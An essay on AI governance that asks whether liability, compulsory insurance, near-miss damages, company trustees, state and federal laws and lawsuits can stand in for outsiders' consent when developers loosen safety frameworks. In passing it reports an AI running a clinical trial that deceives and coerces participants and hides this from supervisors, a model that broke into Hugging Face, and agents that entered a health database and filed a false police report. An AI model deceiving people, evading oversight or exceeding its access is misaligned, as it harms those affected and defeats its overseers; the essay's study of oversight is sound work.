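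Only the payment agreed beforehand amounts to consent, because a business can turn it down or ask for more. The business also has to understand the risk, and the developer usually knows more about it. With damages, a court sets the price, so a business that would have demanded $200,000 might get $50,000, and it has no say in whether the attacks happen. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that somebody could have paid the business, so it can be met even if the business gets nothing.

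### What a liable company counts

Damages can still partly substitute for a vote. If a developer must pay for every loss it causes, harm to outsiders becomes one of the company's own costs. Directors who care only about profit will then refuse to loosen a safety rule when doing so would cause more harm than good.

This works only as long as the company can pay. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm than $30,000 of harm, because either would take everything. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out the consequences. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm an accident would do, and A the company's assets. The best level of care for everybody together is the one that minimises

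x + p(x)L.

A company that considers only its own money, and whose assets are smaller than L, instead minimises roughly

x + p(x)A.

It therefore takes too little care, and it may also take up activities that it should leave alone.

Suppose loosening a safety rule creates a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $5 billion. A company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay $0.5 billion, a tenth of the loss. If the loosening brings in $2 billion, then on average the company gains $1.5 billion, while society as a whole, including the company, loses $3 billion. A company worth $1 trillion would expect to pay a fifth of the loss and would still go ahead.

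The victims might collect far less than $500 billion. Much of an AI company's market value comes from the profits investors expect, and most of that value would disappear after such a disaster. Shareholders would still lose it, so the company can stand to lose more than the victims would receive.

Shavell finds that a company with limited assets has a stronger incentive to take care under negligence, where it pays only if it took too little care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.3 billion and halves the risk in the example. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the company only $0.25 billion in expected payments, so the company does not adopt it. Under negligence, the safeguard frees the company from liability and saves it $0.5 billion, so the company adopts it. Outsiders then bear the remaining expected loss of $2.5 billion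 with no right to damages.

A court must also know what a careful developer would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight, because US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. So a developer could not excuse weakening a safeguard just by showing that its rivals had dropped theirs. But the paper also warns that AI development is so opaque that outsiders can hardly check whether a company's safety measures work.

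Nobody can compensate the dead. Damages for a death go to relatives or the estate, and in most US states they leave out what life was worth to the person who lost it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers changing which losses courts count when somebody dies. Larger awards could make developers more careful, but the people killed would be no better off. People do accept small risks of death for money, for example when they take dangerous jobs, but they receive the money while they are alive.

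Causes are often hard to prove. An attacker may have used several models, and the developers hold many of the records that would show which one helped. Some harm has no cause that a court would recognise. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI releases something harmful in its hurry to stay ahead. A victim could not plausibly hold Meta liable. Similarly, a company whose looser safety rules lead rivals to loosen theirs would probably escape liability for the rivals' accidents.

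A large enough disaster could also stop the courts from working. Weil believes most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too big for anyone to compensate.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each participant another $20 million.

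The developer expects to pay the full $2 billion only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be ten times as large, and at some point it exceeds what the company owns. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe and m the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful claim. For near-miss awards to cover the part of the expected loss that the company would otherwise escape,

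mA ≥ p(L − A).

In the $5 trillion example, that part is $4.5 billion, so m must be at least 0.9%, nine times the chance of the catastrophe.

| Chance of a near miss with a successful claim | Award needed | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 billion | 9% |
| 2% | $225 billion | 45% |
| 0.9% | $500 billion | 100% |
| 0.5% | $900 billion | 180% |

Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely. The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents suggest that some kinds of near miss are fairly common, though a court would have to decide how close each came to something much worse.

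US courts could not simply start making such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove. The award in Weil's example is also 200 times the participants' actual losses, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they could not lift a constitutional limit by themselves.

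The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never occurred. If it settled on 2% instead of 0.2%, the clinical trial would cost the developer $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before any system has failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate more reliable.

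Developers might avoid the awards without becoming much safer. In an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that companies could eliminate the small accidents and do little about the large ones. He therefore wants the award to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects and notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. A company that investigates a danger may create evidence that it knew about the danger.

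In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worried, among other things, that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that a developer that pays for all the harm it does will give up only projects that cost more than they are worth. This holds only if the developer also collects the benefits. A company that pays for every accident but earns only part of what a new treatment is worth to patients may keep a safety rule that the patients would be better off without. Weil would subsidise such benefits directly, which requires a government to identify them.

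If the aim were compensation, the awards would also go mostly to the wrong people. The hundred participants would receive 200 times their losses on top of ordinary damages, while everyone else who had faced the risk of a catastrophe would get nothing. Weil suggests paying part of the money into an AI safety fund, which might help outsiders but would not give them any more say.

### Who would insure a catastrophe?

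Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough money instead, could not deploy the model. The insurer would have something close to a veto over deployment, and its own money would be at stake.

Companies have little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought insurance against a $100,000 loss, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never otherwise bear. For the $500 billion company, the share would be nine tenths.

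Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful. A company takes proper care if its insurer can see how careful it is and sets the premium accordingly, but otherwise full cover removes the company's financial reason to take any. Shavell's example is a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators. An AI developer's insurer would need to know, for instance, how closely staff watch a model during internal tests.

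An insurer with several customers may have a stronger incentive to improve safety than any one of them. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI points out that fireproofing one house also protects its neighbours, and a company insuring the whole neighbourhood gains from all that protection. A company insuring several AI developers would similarly gain from safety research that helped all of them.

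So far, insurers have offered developers little cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, or 0.006% of $5 trillion. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead, but this would not increase the total it could pay, because it already has that money. EconoFact explains that insurers also have no reliable record of large AI losses from which to predict future ones.

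Some insurers have tried to limit their cover for businesses that use AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims, S&P Global reported, while a newer firm, Testudo, was preparing to sell AI cover.

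It is unclear how far the exclusions have spread. A Verisk executive told Insurance Journal that insurers were very interested in them, but he did not know how many had adopted them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (September 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. In October, the chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). That confusion could also hurt outsiders. A patient injured by a clinic's AI system might win in court and then find that the clinic has neither insurance for the claim nor enough money to pay it.

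Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A law requiring full cover for a $5 trillion loss would therefore amount to a ban. A law requiring $50 billion of cover might be workable, but it would raise the expected cost to the company in the example only from $0.5 billion to $0.55 billion.

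The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance up to a limit and capped their liability at that limit, which left the public to bear any losses above it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that such a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, since the developer would no longer worry about the largest losses.

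### Where payment can replace a vote

A payment that the people at risk accept can fully replace a vote when they are few enough to negotiate with, understand the danger and are free to refuse. A hospital that accepts a fee to try a less restricted model has consented, but its patients have not.

When nobody can negotiate in advance, damages are a reasonable substitute for consent if money can repair the loss, as it can for stolen funds, ruined servers or a week's lost sales. The victims must also be able to show who caused the loss, and the developer or its insurer must be able to pay. Hugging Face's losses probably meet these conditions.

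Payment cannot replace a vote on a risk of mass death, or on harm that is untraceable or too large for developers and their insurers to cover. These dangers include the ones the companies wrote their safety frameworks to address. The economic damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm could alone use up most of the value of a $500 billion company. Liability is still worth having for these dangers because it makes a developer take at least part of the loss into account.

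## Who could refuse on the public's behalf?

For the most serious risks, somebody has to be able to refuse before the harm happens. Several bodies already claim to act for the public, including trustees, a board committee, attorneys general, regulators and courts. How well any of them could represent outsiders, who have no vote in the decision, depends on who appoints it, what information it is allowed to see, whether it can block a loosening or only comment on one, and how much delay it adds.

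### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its public purpose. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic for their own benefit. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets them choose and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic planned for that number to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The company picked the first five trustees. Under the 2023 arrangement, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic, and outsiders have no part in the choice.

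If the trustees chose four directors on a board of seven, those four could block any loosening. But directors make up their own minds and owe their legal duties to the company, not to the trustees, so a director chosen by the Trust may still vote to loosen the policy. By February 2026 the Trust had chosen at least two of Anthropic's directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, and the vote to loosen the policy was still unanimous. Kreps and Hastings may well have thought the change was good for the public.

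The April 2026 revision mostly made the trustees better informed. It gave them regular briefings from Anthropic and a say over outside reviews of Risk Reports. A reviewer who needs the trustees' approval has less reason to please the company. Neither change lets the trustees stop an amendment.

Critics doubt the Trust could survive a serious dispute with investors. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust, or its powers, without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out in 2024 that the company had not published the size of the supermajority required. If the threshold was low, a few large investors could have removed the check. Anthropic defended the provision on the grounds that the Trust is an experiment that may need repair, and that the required supermajority would rise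 as the trustees gained power.

The public also cannot make the trustees do their job. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, three lawyers who described the arrangement in 2023, wrote that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. People put at risk by a loosened rule have no such right, whereas a child neglected by a guardian can at least get help from a court.

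### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the operating company. The Foundation's board fills its own vacancies, and a few of its members sit on the Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the restructuring.

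OpenAI's amendment procedure gives this committee oversight without a veto. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general set before accepting the restructuring give it a stronger power. It can require extra safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. So although the committee cannot stop OpenAI from loosening a rule, it can block the release of a model that only the looser rule would allow. For an outsider, this is nearly as good as a veto over the rule change, as long as the committee is willing to use the power and the danger comes from a release. The second condition does not always hold, since the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

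The committee is less independent than Anthropic's trustees in one respect. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board. Kolter did not, though he could attend its meetings. Delaware's conditions are meant to address this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. That duty is much stricter than the ordinary one for a public-benefit corporation.

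The public benefits from a charity, but members of the public generally have no standing to enforce its purpose, so charity law has long let the state's attorney general sue on their behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected, kept this authority over the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI agreed to notify them before significant changes in its governance. A revised safety framework is probably not such a change. An attorney general who objected to a revised framework would have to show that the Foundation had betrayed its purpose or broken its agreement, which is much harder than showing that it had taken a risk most people would refuse.

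### Laws that require an explanation

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The statute does not say what the justification must contain, and an analysis for the California Legislature noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures.

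Suppose a developer weakens a safeguard on March 1 and publishes its reasons on March 31. Outsiders bear the risk for a month without having heard of it, and they continue to bear it after the reasons are published. Notice is not consent, because the people who receive it cannot refuse. Notice does not change the number of votes needed, k, and it changes the outsiders' loss, X, only if publicity makes the directors reconsider.

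Outsiders may sometimes find out sooner. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, and a large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework. A loosened rule on internal testing is harder for them to detect. The developer sends summaries of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and California's public records law does not cover those summaries.

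The statute gives a company a good reason to amend a rule before breaking it. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only California's attorney general can bring, but there is no penalty for changing the framework first and explaining why. Even the maximum penalty for a violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest developer in the "large" class, whose $500 million a year comes to about $1.4 million a day.

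The duty to publish may also not cover the documents that matter most. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under the California law. Anthropic likewise published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. If the law applies only to the document each company designates, a company could loosen its voluntary policy without triggering the 30-day rule. It could not lawfully keep advertising a safeguard it had dropped, however, because misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

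The law helps one group of insiders speak for outsiders. Employees who work on safety incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no rule, and the company may not punish them for it. But if they reported a dangerous loosening of a safety rule, the attorney general would have no power under this law to stop it.

New York copied the rule almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrites the state's RAISE Act, gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. New York is stricter than California in two other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and an office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any unusual schedule for reporting internal risks. According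 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

That office may matter more than the penalties. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can make its own rules. If its authority allows, it could ask for notice before a loosened rule takes effect, which would at least give people time to object.

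Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must send the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office therefore learns more than the Californian public does, and sooner, but both learn only after the company has decided. The AI Act also lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, a power that neither state law contains. That power does not extend to the company's policies, and it applies only within the EU, although an attack that a model makes possible could cause harm elsewhere.

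CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among governments that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. The governments also agree that the company decides on changes to its framework and then explains them.

### Permission before release

Three bills in Congress would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

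| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Must a developer get approval before release? | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Yes | It must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
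| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval works as a licence | Yes |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system. Schiff announced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Jay Obernolte sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described that version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

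None of the bills in this comparison makes a company ask permission to change its safety policy. The regulator would judge models instead. That would still weaken the effect of many loosenings, because a company that relaxed its framework could find that its next model failed the government's test. Judging models would do less about one already on sale. If a company weakened the filters on an old model, a rule about releases would help only if the law treated the altered model as a new one.

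The SAFE AI Act would have the broadest scope. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so the Act would cover the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow. This power comes closest to a veto over policy, since a board could not drop a limit the government required it to keep. Company frameworks would then matter mainly where they committed companies to more than the law required.

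According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also require safety frameworks and punish violations with civil penalties. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. A company that revised its rules as often as Anthropic has recently could do so several times in those 18 months.

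The federal government has already begun to review models without such a law. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a supposedly voluntary system and noted doubts about whether companies could really decline. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called it a licensing system in all but name. The administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Such a system might well stop a dangerous release, but outsiders who have never seen the rules cannot tell what the reviewers are protecting them from, or complain that a reviewer applied the rules badly.

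### Asking a judge

Courts differ from all these bodies because an outsider can start the process. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), one of the groups says it aims to stop systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

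The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face breach and then alleges several smaller incidents. In one, an AI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. In another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs rely on a California statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

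The statute suits people who want to prevent harm, because a judge can order a company to stop, though plaintiffs cannot collect damages. Plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, so someone who only faces a higher risk of death cannot sue under it. In 2023, however, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation meets this requirement when it diverts staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission, so an advocacy group can sometimes sue when the people it speaks for cannot.

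This suit may be hard to win, because judges seldom halt a whole industry and it seeks far more than the reversal of one loosened rule. A narrower suit might accuse a developer of breaking a safety promise while still advertising it. But it would protect outsiders only while the promise stood, since a company that follows California's procedure can lawfully change its framework and explain the change a month later.

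Outsiders can also go to court to challenge a slowdown. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit from September, which claims that four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this may have harmed paying subscribers. Those subscribers have no vote on safety frameworks either. If both suits went forward, the companies might have to defend the legality of slowing down before one judge and of failing to stop before another.

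| Body | Who appoints it | What it may know | Can it block a loosening? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Regular briefings, Risk Reports, outside reviews they request | No, but they can block some Risk Reports and choose directors | A consultation |
| OpenAI's committee | The Foundation's board | Material changes and OpenAI's safety practices | No, but it can halt a release | Little, unless it steps in |
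| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | State voters | Significant governance changes in advance | Only by going to court | None, unless they sue |
| California and New York regulators | State officials | Incidents, summaries of internal risks, published changes | No | None beforehand |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Unredacted updates within five business days | No, but the Commission can restrict a model in the EU | None beforehand |
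| Regulator under the MONITOR Act | Federal government | Results from independent evaluators | No, but it could refuse a release | As long as approval takes |
| Regulator under the SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Its own tests inside the companies | Partly, through binding standards | Testing time, after an 18-month start |
| A court | Voters or elected officials | Evidence that the parties produce | Yes, if the practice is illegal | Weeks for an urgent order, often years for a verdict |

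### Objections to a veto

The company can win over the people who are supposed to restrain it. Regulators often come from the industry they regulate and hope to return to it, and trustees may grow fond of executives they meet every month. The SAFE AI Act would increase this danger by placing evaluators inside the companies. Bank supervisors in the United States have long worked that way. A 2009 review by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks.

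A captured veto is usually useless instead of harmful, however. Take the board of seven that cannot tell good loosenings from bad ones, and give the outside reviewer from that example a chance c of being captured and approving everything. Under simple majority, one good proposal and one bad one are together worth about

0.87 × (0.3 − 2.3c).

The result falls below zero once c passes 13%, and a flat ban on loosening would then be better. Even at c = 1 it is −1.75, the same as with no reviewer. Outsiders would do worse than that only if the reviewer's approval made directors or the public less careful, which could well happen when a company can advertise that an independent body has checked its work.

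Officials can also be biased towards refusing. Everyone will know who approved a model that helps to cause a disaster, but few patients will ever know that a model the regulator held back would have saved them. A duty to publish the expected harm from each refusal might help, although nobody can estimate that harm well.

Ignorance is a separate problem from bias. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. The coalition still wanted the government to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits. This is consistent, because officials who can only comment on a release have to accept whatever evidence the company offers, but the power to refuse would let them demand more before approving it. Federal officials already seem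 to be using such leverage. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

Reviewers who work closely with a company tend to know the most about it, but they are also more likely to be captured by it. To reduce that risk, a regulator could rotate its evaluators between developers so that none of them spends years with the same staff.

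A national regulator does not represent most outsiders, even when it works perfectly. The Australians whose healthcare database appears in the complaint cannot vote for Congress. Congress could tell the regulator to count deaths abroad as heavily as deaths at home, but foreigners could not vote out officials who ignored the instruction.

Several governments could each have a veto instead. If every regulator judged independently and was as accurate as the uncaptured reviewer, then with the undiscriminating board under simple majority, the pair would be worth 0.26 with one regulator, 0.60 with two, 0.62 with three and 0.51 with five. Five regulators would block almost every bad change, but also about two in five of the good changes that the board approved. Real regulators would read many of the same test results, so each extra one would add less than these figures suggest. The countries with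 vetoes would also probably be those with AI companies or large markets, so a Bolivian or a Malawian would be no better represented than before.

Approval takes time, and a slow regulator can cause deaths, but delay weakens the case for a veto less than critics might expect. While an application waits, the old rule stays in force, which postpones good and bad loosenings alike. If the wait uses up the same share of each change's useful life, it reduces the value of having a reviewer but cannot turn a gain into a loss. The perceptive board does better with the reviewer (0.63) than with its own best rule (0.39) until the wait takes up about 38% of that life, or four and a half months for a change that would be useful for a year. The delay need not apply to tightening, so a company that finds a new danger could still act the same day.

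The regulator needs enough staff to keep within such a limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, says that a requirement to test models before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. It suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

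A deadline would protect developers from an endless wait, but the law would have to settle what happens when the regulator misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a company can get a dangerous change through by submitting more paperwork than the staff can read. If it counts as refusal, a government that dislikes AI can stop the whole industry by leaving the regulator's posts unfilled, and patients waiting for a treatment will have no decision to appeal.
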